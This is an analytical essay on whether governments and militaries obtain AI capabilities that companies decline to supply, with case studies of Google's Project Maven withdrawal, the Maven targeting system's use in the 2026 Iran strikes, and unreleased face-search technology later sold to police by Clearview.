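# Will governments and militaries build the AI that companies decline to build?

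## How the pressures on a company differ from those on a state

Private companies, rather than governments, build today's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some decline to build certain things, or limit how customers may use the systems they sell. Governments and armed forces often want the capabilities that these companies withhold, and can use their own money, legal powers and staff to get them. So it is unclear how much a company achieves by declining.

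Two disputes made the question prominent. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew a US Department of Defense contract for software that recognised objects in drone footage. In February 2026, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the order followed Anthropic's decision not to open its models to every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and "the Pentagon" refers to it under either name.

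Voluntary restraint is a developer's decision, not required by law, to leave a capability unbuilt or unreleased, or to limit its use. A company that makes this decision "declines", while "refuses" is better kept for a model that turns down a request. Substitution occurs when a state replaces a supplier that declines, either with another company or with its own staff. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military or security purposes. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

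### Four ways to decline

A company declines most thoroughly by not building the capability at all. A state that wants it must then find the researchers, data and computing power, and start more or less from scratch. Leaving a capability out of a general-purpose model is harder than it sounds. Patell and Guest (2026) point out that dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general ability, in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI. A developer who wants a model without these abilities would have to suppress or remove them on purpose. A company can therefore stay out of the weapons business and still train a model that is good at weapons work.

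A company can also build the capability and keep it in-house, as large technology companies did with face search. Some people then know how to make it, and everyone else has learned that it can work. A state may try to buy it privately, compel its release, or find a less reluctant company to copy it.

Companies also set limits by contract, through usage policies that list what a customer may not do with a model. The customer already has the capability, so these limits hold only to the extent that the company can notice a breach and is willing to cut the customer off. Governments tend to prefer an "any lawful use" clause, which lets them use a model for anything the law allows. To get past a usage policy, a state needs different contract wording but no new research.

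Finally, a company can train the model itself to refuse certain requests. Patell and Guest distinguish what an AI system is able to do from what it is disposed to do, and trained refusal changes the disposition but leaves the ability intact. They describe reliable refusal as an unsolved technical problem, because users keep finding ways to draw out behaviour that developers meant to block. They also say that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, can cheaply undo refusal training. Anyone can therefore remove the refusals from an open-weight model, whose weights are available to download, run and modify. Companies themselves sometimes offer a government version, a model adapted for state customers that often refuses fewer requests than the public one.

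A state generally needs the most effort to replace a capability that a company never built and the least to get around a trained refusal, but this order can vary. If a closed model runs only on its developer's own servers, a trained refusal may be harder to get around than a contract clause, because the clause restrains only a customer who intends to honour it or fears the consequences of a breach.

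### Where the pressures differ

Money is the easiest pressure to measure. In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards of up to 200 million dollars each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's annualised revenue in late October 2026 as about 81 billion dollars. The most Anthropic could receive from its award is about a quarter of one per cent of that, or less than a day's sales. Annualised figures can overstate a growing company's revenue, but the award is also small compared with the 16.8 billion dollars that Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, reports for the third quarter alone. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, estimated in June 2026 that business customers brought in 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and counted more than 1,000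 of them on contracts worth over a million dollars a year.

A state has much more power over companies that make missiles or fighter aircraft than over AI companies. It is usually the only lawful customer at home, so a weapons manufacturer that declines its order has few others to sell to. AI has not followed this pattern for some time. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) observed that the Pentagon was no longer the main funder or buyer of AI with military uses, and that its influence over the direction of the field was shrinking as a result. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) cites an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending has since grown, from $269 million in 2022 to $4,323 million in 2023. Anthropic took in nearly four times the 2023 figure in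 a single quarter of 2026, even though that figure is higher than what the Pentagon actually paid.

If a frontier developer risked only the contract, it could turn the Pentagon away with little loss. But a state is also a regulator, and it can put pressure on a company through the company's other customers. After the dispute of early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a US legal finding that bars a supplier from certain government systems on security grounds. In its prospectus, filed before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warns investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute however the courts rule. According to Nolan, the company also warns that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or ask for extra contractual protection. The confidence of a thousand large business customers matters far more to the company than the contract did, so government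 pressure is probably most effective when it threatens that confidence.

Reputation with the public pulls companies in the other direction, at least in the United States. YouGov (2026) found in March 2026 that Americans were more likely to support than to oppose limits on the military's use of AI tools. Morning Consult polled 1,976 US adults while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. ITIF (2026) published the results, in which 79% wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75% thought AI was not yet reliable enough. A company that declines to supply autonomous weapons therefore takes the more popular position, though these polls did not measure whether people choose a chatbot on such grounds.

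A state can avoid much of this exposure by classifying its work. Patell and Guest discuss the problem this creates for a foreign rival, which would need to know that the United States had no hidden powerful AI systems. Establishing that might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out secret data centres. Voters and journalists have even less information than a rival state. Companies also keep secrets, including unreleased models, but anyone can test a product that is on public sale.

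Companies are more exposed to legal liability than states are. Everyone a company harms can sue it, and Anthropic's prospectus raises the possibility that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The US Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but makes an exception for combat activities in time of war. In 1988 the Supreme Court held, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, that a contractor who builds equipment to reasonably precise government specifications can share in the government's protection. A supplier may therefore run less legal risk selling to an army than selling the same technology to the public, so fear of lawsuits does not by itself explain why a company would turn the army down.

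Companies face pressure from their staff that states hardly face in the same form. Engineers who object to a project can leave for a competitor, and skilled AI researchers seldom lack offers. Soldiers cannot resign in the middle of an operation, and officials have a duty to defend the country that no company has. Some executives still feel that duty. Alexander Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, wrote in 2020 of owing soldiers sent into danger "what they need to do their job". Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, worried about military organisations because he thought they put duty ahead of morality. Aiken and colleagues quote both.

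Companies and armies also need different things from a model. A company sells more or less the same model to schools, banks, hospitals and hobbyists. If the model will plan an attack for one customer, the company has to work hard to stop it from doing so for the rest, so the easiest solution is to make the model cautious for everybody. An army wants particular capabilities, whether or not they would suit other users, and it judges them against what an adversary has or may soon have.

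Fear of that adversary also moves public opinion. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 US adults in which 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building such weapons. The fear can extend to civilian research. Patell and Guest cite work showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

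### The opposite case

All this suggests careful companies and reckless states. There is a good deal to be said for the reverse.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has taken on 900.9 billion dollars in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. A company with bills of that size has to keep selling, which means it has to keep releasing better models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus as a plan centred on using AI models to improve the next generation of models, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails. Defence ministries have a similar fear of rivals. Companies also release their products to the public, including criminals, and the prospectus lists malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure among the likely misuses.

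In June 2026 the state held a company back when the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to take two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. A commentator in Fortune (2026) complained of a "chilling effect" and suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate before its next release for fear of losing billions to a similar order. Anyone who thought the models were dangerous would see that hesitation as the purpose of the order.

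Armed forces work under rules that have no real counterpart in consumer software. The law of war requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. Commanders also need weapons that do only what they are ordered to do, because an unpredictable weapon endangers their own troops. Armies therefore test weapons before fielding them, though the testing has had lapses. But a weapon that obeys every order will also obey an unlawful one, and a commander may see a model's trained refusal as a malfunction.

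People who work in national security generally seem reluctant to hand decisions to machines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, published in September 2026, draws on a survey of 111 experts in the field. The institute's summary of the results, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, reports that 96% agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems. More than a third called the lack of international norms for military use "extremely concerning", a rating that none of them gave to any other risk. The survey is small, and the institute ran it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it is better evidence that some people in the profession hold these views than of how common the views are.

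Legislatures can stop a military programme by cutting its funding. The US Congress did this in 2003 to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The same law still allowed some of the project's tools to be used in classified foreign-intelligence work, so the cut ended the project without ruling out further use of its technology.

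States also sometimes restrain themselves towards one another. Patell and Guest note that at points in the Cold War the United States shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win. They also explain why such restraint is hard to trust when the potential gain is large. A country that made a promise when its rivals were equally powerful may not keep it after a sudden gain in power, and the officials who made it may change their minds or lose their jobs. A company could similarly rewrite its usage policy under a new chief executive or after a bad year.

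Companies and states seem to be reckless about different things. Companies are under pressure to make general abilities widely available, while states are under pressure to acquire specific ones, such as targeting, surveillance and cyber-attack, and to keep them from everyone else. Most of the capabilities that companies decline to supply are of this second kind. States want these most, and the checks on their pursuit of them depend on lawyers, legislators and inspectors who can see what is going on.

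### What AI workers think of military work

Staff opinion is one of the pressures on companies, and repeated surveys have measured it. One of the earliest, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), surveyed 524 researchers in September and October 2019 who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military work, particularly logistics algorithms. They also had little trust in national militaries to develop AI in the public interest, whereas the American public ranked the military among its most trusted institutions.

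Surveys of people in industry found milder opposition. Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at US companies between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses. Of those who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative. CSET notes elsewhere that only 7% felt extremely negative.

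In an experiment within the same survey, each respondent read about one imaginary Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather to help with disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on the project. Only eight of the 19 people (42%) who read about augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle were willing. The groups were tiny, but the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size, since it also appeared when the researchers compared the pooled humanitarian versions of the contracts with the pooled battlefield versions.

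How people said they would respond to a contract may matter more than how they felt about it. Across all versions, 36% would have expressed interest in joining the project, 24% would have done nothing and 20% would have avoided working on it. For the battlefield contracts, avoidance was the most common answer. An employer can still staff a project that some employees avoid by substituting others in the company who are interested.

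RAND, a US research organisation with close ties to the Pentagon, ran a larger survey at about the same time. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that 1,178 software engineers responded between December 2020 and April 2021, drawn from defence contractors, Silicon Valley companies and computer science alumni. At least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. In a later comparison of the two surveys, CSET reports that 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with lethal force without human supervision, though most accepted a wide range of other military applications.

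These surveys are now out of date. The newest large one, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4,260 responses from researchers in 92 countries who had published AI papers. When asked how government funding for AI should change, they were much less enthusiastic about military AI than about healthcare and education. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the real-world effects. But the survey ran in June and July 2024, before the Pentagon contracts of 2025 and the break with Anthropic, and 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The results are therefore weak evidence of the mood inside a frontier company at the end of 2026.

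The surveys of workers all have low response rates (7.6% for O'Donovan and colleagues, 4% for Aiken and colleagues, and 1.1% for RAND), so people with strong feelings may be over- or underrepresented. Still, in all of them, objections grow as the work comes closer to killing and further from human control. A company therefore has some support from its staff for refusing to work on autonomous weapons, but much less for avoiding military work altogether.

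An average is a poor guide to what happens inside a company, because a determined minority can do a lot. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, AI researchers who openly oppose military work, list open letters, petitions, sit-ins, strikes and whistleblowing as the means available. They claim only that the protest at Google slowed the company's approach to the military, which is probably right.

### An illustration of substitution

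Suppose, for illustration, that four companies could supply a capability and each has a 70% chance of declining, independently of the others. The chance that all four decline is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The state therefore has about a 76% chance of finding a willing supplier, even though each company will probably decline.

For a 90% chance that all four suppliers decline, each must decline with a probability of about 0.974, the fourth root of 0.9. The table shows the chance that every supplier declines for different numbers of suppliers.

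| Chance that each company declines | 1 supplier | 2 suppliers | 4 suppliers | 8 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 0.974 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The weakest assumption here is that the companies decide independently. They watch one another, hire from the same pool of people and are subject to the same laws. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared norm takes hold and all four decline. If it does not take hold, each decides alone and declines with a probability of 0.4. Any single company still declines 70% of the time, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. But the chance that all four decline is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁴, or about 0.51, more than double the earlier figure. A law forbidding the sale would do more, because it would also raise each company's own probability of declining.

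Anthropic appears to reason along these lines about its own pace of development. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) notes that the filing came weeks after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay for slowing the most advanced models. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Joint restraint is legally difficult, however, because agreements between rivals not to sell something are suspect under competition law.

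Rewards for breaking ranks lower the chance that all the companies decline. Each company that declines leaves more money and government goodwill for those that remain. Suppose four companies decide in turn, and as each one declines, the next becomes less likely to do so, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The chance that all four decline is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.08. Punishing the first company to decline could also make those still deciding less likely to decline.

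The number of suppliers can also change. An open-weight model that is good enough for the task is in effect an additional supplier, and a government can use it without any company's agreement. There is then no chance of a complete refusal of supply. The same is true if the government's own staff can build the system.

A single company's decision still matters, because the substitutes for its product differ. Suppose four suppliers' products are 0, 3, 6 and 12 months behind the best one, and the state takes the best it can get. If each company independently has a 70% chance of declining, the state gets a product 76% of the time but the leading one only 30% of the time. When it gets one, the product is on average about three and a half months behind the best. Actual delays would be longer, since a new supplier has to negotiate a contract, pass security checks and fit its software into existing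 systems, and users have to learn it. A delay of a few months may be trivial for an office tool but serious for a cyber-defence team in a crisis. It may also give a legislature or a court enough time to step in, if it chooses to.

### Four questions for each case

Real cases never come with probabilities attached. They do leave contracts, announcements and dates, and from these it is usually possible to answer four questions:

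1. What exactly did the company decline: to build the capability, to release it, to permit a use of it, or to let its model comply with certain requests?
2. Who still wanted it, and for what purpose?
3. Who supplied it instead, and how soon?
4. What did the company's decision change, whether in time, quality or cost to the state, in the rules that other suppliers work under, or in the fortunes of the company itself?

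## Google and Project Maven, 2018 to 2026

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, also worried about how quickly China was adopting AI for military use. Maven began with the narrow task of developing software to detect and label objects in the footage, such as vehicles and people, so that analysts could concentrate on the parts that mattered. People had labelled about 150,000 images to train the software by December 2017. By then American special forces had used it in East Africa against the militant group al-Shabaab, and analysts had begun using it on drone missions against Islamic State.

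### What Google supplied and gave up

Google signed its Maven contract in September 2017, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). It worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, which The Intercept (2018) describes as a way of concealing Google's part. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reports that Google described the work as a small, "non-offensive" deal to provide open-source AI software that could flag drone images for people to review. Google executives played it down as a $9 million contract, but according to The Intercept, they expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

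After the press revealed Project Maven in March 2018, about 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty at Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reports that they wanted him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy against building warfare technology. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports a dozen resignations. Engadget wrote of "dozens", but the lower figure matches the reporting of Gizmodo, which broke the story.

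On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Google did not end the contract early, so the Pentagon had nine months to find a replacement.

Pichai published AI principles the following week. They committed Google not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to ...". They also ruled out "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

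These limits might not have ruled out Maven. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of labelling objects in video was to help analysts, and few internationally accepted norms restrict what an army may film in a war zone. But at first the company applied the principles more strictly than their wording required. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the necessary security certifications.

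### From labelled video to proposed targets

Maven always had suppliers besides Google. ECS Federal led the integration of AI into the project from 2017, and at least 21 companies eventually contributed. In December 2019 the press reported that Palantir had taken over Google's work. The Pentagon therefore went at most nine months without a replacement after Google's contract lapsed, and there may have been no gap.

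Maven was in combat use by October 2019. During the American raid in Syria that month that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) that the attack killed two men and severed the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), a companion investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm there increased after Maven arrived, but the US also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could explain some or all of the increase.

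The Pentagon started Maven with $70 million and gave it $221 million in fiscal year 2020. Palantir's part grew into the Maven Smart System, a single program that lets staff follow a battle and choose targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the system from $480 million to $1.3 billion for the period to 2029. Over five years, that would be about $260 million a year, close to what Google had hoped to earn.

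Maven also gained users. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had about 13,000 accounts in 2024, though only about 2,500 people logged in several times a week. Maven had more than 20,000 active users across the armed forces in May 2025 and close to 25,000 by March 2026. NATO bought its own version in 2025.

The Maven Smart System turns sensor data into a proposed target in several steps:

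1. It collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted communications and other sources. Central Command had connected 179 of these by 2024.
2. Object-recognition models search the images and mark what they detect. Yellow outlines show possible targets, and blue ones show friendly forces or places that the military must not strike.
3. The program combines these detections with other intelligence on a shared map.
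4. An operator approves or rejects each proposed target and puts the approved ones in order of priority.
5. The software suggests a weapon for each target, based on what is nearby, what it is carrying and how long it would take to arrive.
6. Once a person decides to fire, the program can send that decision directly to the weapon system.

A person approves each target, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon, but that person has much less time to decide. In an army exercise in 2020, the targeting process took 743 minutes, and the army later cut it to under a minute. One senior targeting officer estimated in 2024 that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it.

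### Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the system to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites five people who said that Israeli forces were also using Maven.

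Maven then included Anthropic's Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who says the Pentagon has since replaced Claude with other companies' models. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is hard to tell from these figures how many targets the software discovered. Armed forces keep lists of targets for wars they think likely, and much of Maven's work that day may have been sorting and matching sites that planners already knew.

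A strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) reports 123 children killed, and Klare's article reports more than 170 people killed in total. President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike, which used a Tomahawk missile, and that outdated targeting data might have caused it.

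Most later reports say the data was old. Air Force Times notes that the school had opened several years earlier and had its own website. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who pointed to satellite images showing new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who did not compare those images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

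The reports differ about who or what failed. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had disregarded repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years before, but the note was missed and the military's systems did not share information with one another. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review, which reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed to the strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) similarly reports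 that the Pentagon's investigation found outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting to be contributing causes.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings, but O'Connor reports that it had not by 26 November 2026. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked it whether anyone used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target.

These accounts can be reconciled. If a database lists a school as a military building, a targeting program can repeat the mistake without malfunctioning, and do so faster than a large team of analysts. Semafor's sources could then be right to blame people for the error, and the Pentagon review could also be right that relying on Maven contributed to the deaths. But Maven's main selling point is that it brings scattered information together, so a missed note in a separate system still weakens its supporters' case.

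Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for their AI tools to include features to prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". A supplier with doubts about the work might have pressed for those features, but no one can know whether Google would have, or whether the Pentagon would have listened.

### Google's return

Google returned to large Pentagon contracts well before it changed its principles. In December 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a military cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. It had also agreed in 2021 to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government under the Project Nimbus contract.

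In February 2025 Google removed the limits on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the change in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In place of the limits, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

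This explains why Google wanted to work with democratic governments, which the 2018 principles already explicitly allowed, but not why it needed to drop its promise not to build weapons. It is an even weaker explanation for dropping the surveillance promise, which only ruled out surveillance that violated international norms.

Later in 2025 Google took a Pentagon contract to develop prototypes with its frontier models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) examines this agreement and several others. In April 2026 Google allowed the Pentagon to use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks.

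Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the agreement states Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Experts said this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research organisation LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use the government wants. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on some kinds of domestic surveillance, although less of its text was public.

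A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that models like Gemini were still too large and slow to run on board a drone. He was more worried about the precedent, arguing that once a company has handed over general-purpose models with few limits, it will find it much harder to tighten the terms when the models become more capable.

Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000. That was about a quarter of the number who signed in 2018, when Google had less than half as many staff. Management told employees that Google "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so.

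Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop the agreement. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts lobbying Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner also describes Hassabis insisting that the company's AI principles "haven't changed".

A Google director also resigned in June over the military contracts (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work. Biddle (2026) interviewed her for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The BBC found several more staff who had recently resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*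 (2026).

The protesters had less leverage than in 2018. Layoffs had made tech workers' jobs less secure, and a former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise. The company could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for declining them.

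### Did the withdrawal change more than the supplier?

Google's departure probably changed little for the Pentagon. Maven's funding grew after Google left, Palantir was doing the work within nine months, and American forces used the software in combat in 2019. The Pentagon could keep using the open-source software Google had supplied without Google's consent, but it lost the help of Google's engineers. That may have slowed the project, since Google was one of the strongest companies in image recognition, and the 12-hour targeting exercise of 2020 suggests that the system was still clumsy. The army's later progress shows that any setback was temporary.

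The case for a larger effect rests mainly on what happened to Google. The classified agreement of 2026 came just over seven years after the Maven contract ended. Google's limits on weapons and surveillance lasted more than six and a half years, from June 2018 to February 2025. Nolan reports that the protest left the company wary of any project for the US defence industry. Google's withdrawal from the $10 billion cloud competition is the best evidence that this wariness led it to give up potential revenue. The 2022 cloud contract shows that the wariness had faded considerably before the company changed its principles.

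There is less evidence that the protest shaped the Pentagon's rules. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its AI systems: they should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. An advisory board chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had proposed them a few months earlier. The timing makes some influence plausible, and officials had reason to reassure engineers after losing Google. But the Pentagon was buying so much AI that it might well have written principles anyway, and these did not forbid any of the uses Google's staff had objected to.

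Google's withdrawal also gave a larger role to Palantir, which was much less likely to withdraw. Palantir had worked for armed forces and intelligence agencies for years, and people who objected to such work had little reason to join the company.

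## Face search: withheld by large companies, sold to police by a small one

By 2011, years before the protests over Maven, Google's engineers had built software that could identify strangers in a photograph, and the company decided on ethical grounds not to release it. Facebook later made the same choice. The start-up Clearview AI then built a face search engine from pictures on the public internet and sold it to American police.

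### How a face search works

Software finds the face in a photograph, then crops and straightens it. A neural network converts this image into a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Training adjusts the network until pictures of the same person give vectors close together and pictures of different people give vectors far apart.

Clearview uses crawlers, programs that go from web page to web page copying faces and other information, to fill its database, according to the British ruling *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025). A customer uploads a picture, and the search returns the photographs with the closest vectors, along with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal a person's name, relationships, politics and religion, according to the US federal appeals court ruling *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer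 Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026).

Unlocking a phone or checking a passport at a border gate uses the same kind of vector, but the task is much easier because the software compares one live face with one stored face. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. An impostor at the gate then has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. A database search compares one face with every stored image, so searching 60 billion images, roughly the number Clearview now advertises, would produce about 60,000 false matches. A stricter threshold removes most of them but also loses some genuine matches.

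Face search engines return a ranked list, with lookalikes further down, and leave a person to judge the matches. Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who exposed Clearview, said in a talk published by UVA Law that police have arrested a handful of people because they looked like someone else, after investigators trusted the computer's suggestion and did too little checking of their own.

### What Google and Facebook had built

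In CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces*, Hartmut Neven, who ran image-recognition development at Google, promised to release face recognition "once we have acceptable privacy models in place". Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, sounded less willing in May 2011, when he described a database of faces as "crossing the creepy line" and thought Google was unlikely to build one, according to Newser's *Google* (2011). About two weeks later he told a conference that Google had already built the technology and withheld it, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then stopped.

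Schmidt later told a Minnesota audience that the system had a 50% chance of identifying someone who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online, the Star Tribune reported. The system Google withheld was therefore much weaker than the one police would later buy, though Google could presumably have improved it.

Facebook's progress is easier to follow because the company published some of its research. In 2014 its DeepFace software correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person 97.25% of the time, compared with 97.53% for people, according to History of Information's *DeepFace, Facial Verification Software Developed at Facebook, Approaches Human Ability*. An error rate of nearly 3% could still produce tens of millions of false matches in a database of a billion faces. That error rate matters much less when the software only has to pick a face from a user's few hundred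 friends, as Facebook's photo tagging did.

By about 2017, a Facebook engineer was wearing a prototype on his head that could identify people he met. Six years later, the company had still not released such a product, according to a New York Times article quoted in *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition* (Schneier, 2023). Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Facebook's parent company, Meta, told staff in 2021 that a device for naming people at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate, according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*.

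Conscience was probably part of the explanation. In Allyn's *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (2023), Hill says Schmidt worried about what a dictator might do with the technology. But Hill also said in Virginia that Facebook feared, with good reason, that face-recognition glasses might be illegal. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent. Facebook settled one such case for $650 million and Google another for $100 million, both over features much less invasive than a search engine for strangers. Those settlements came long after Schmidt's decision, so they explain Facebook's later caution better than Google's original choice.

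### Clearview's cheap copy

Schmidt had also predicted in May 2011 that some company "is going to cross that line". Clearview launched its app in 2017, according to Harvard's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023).

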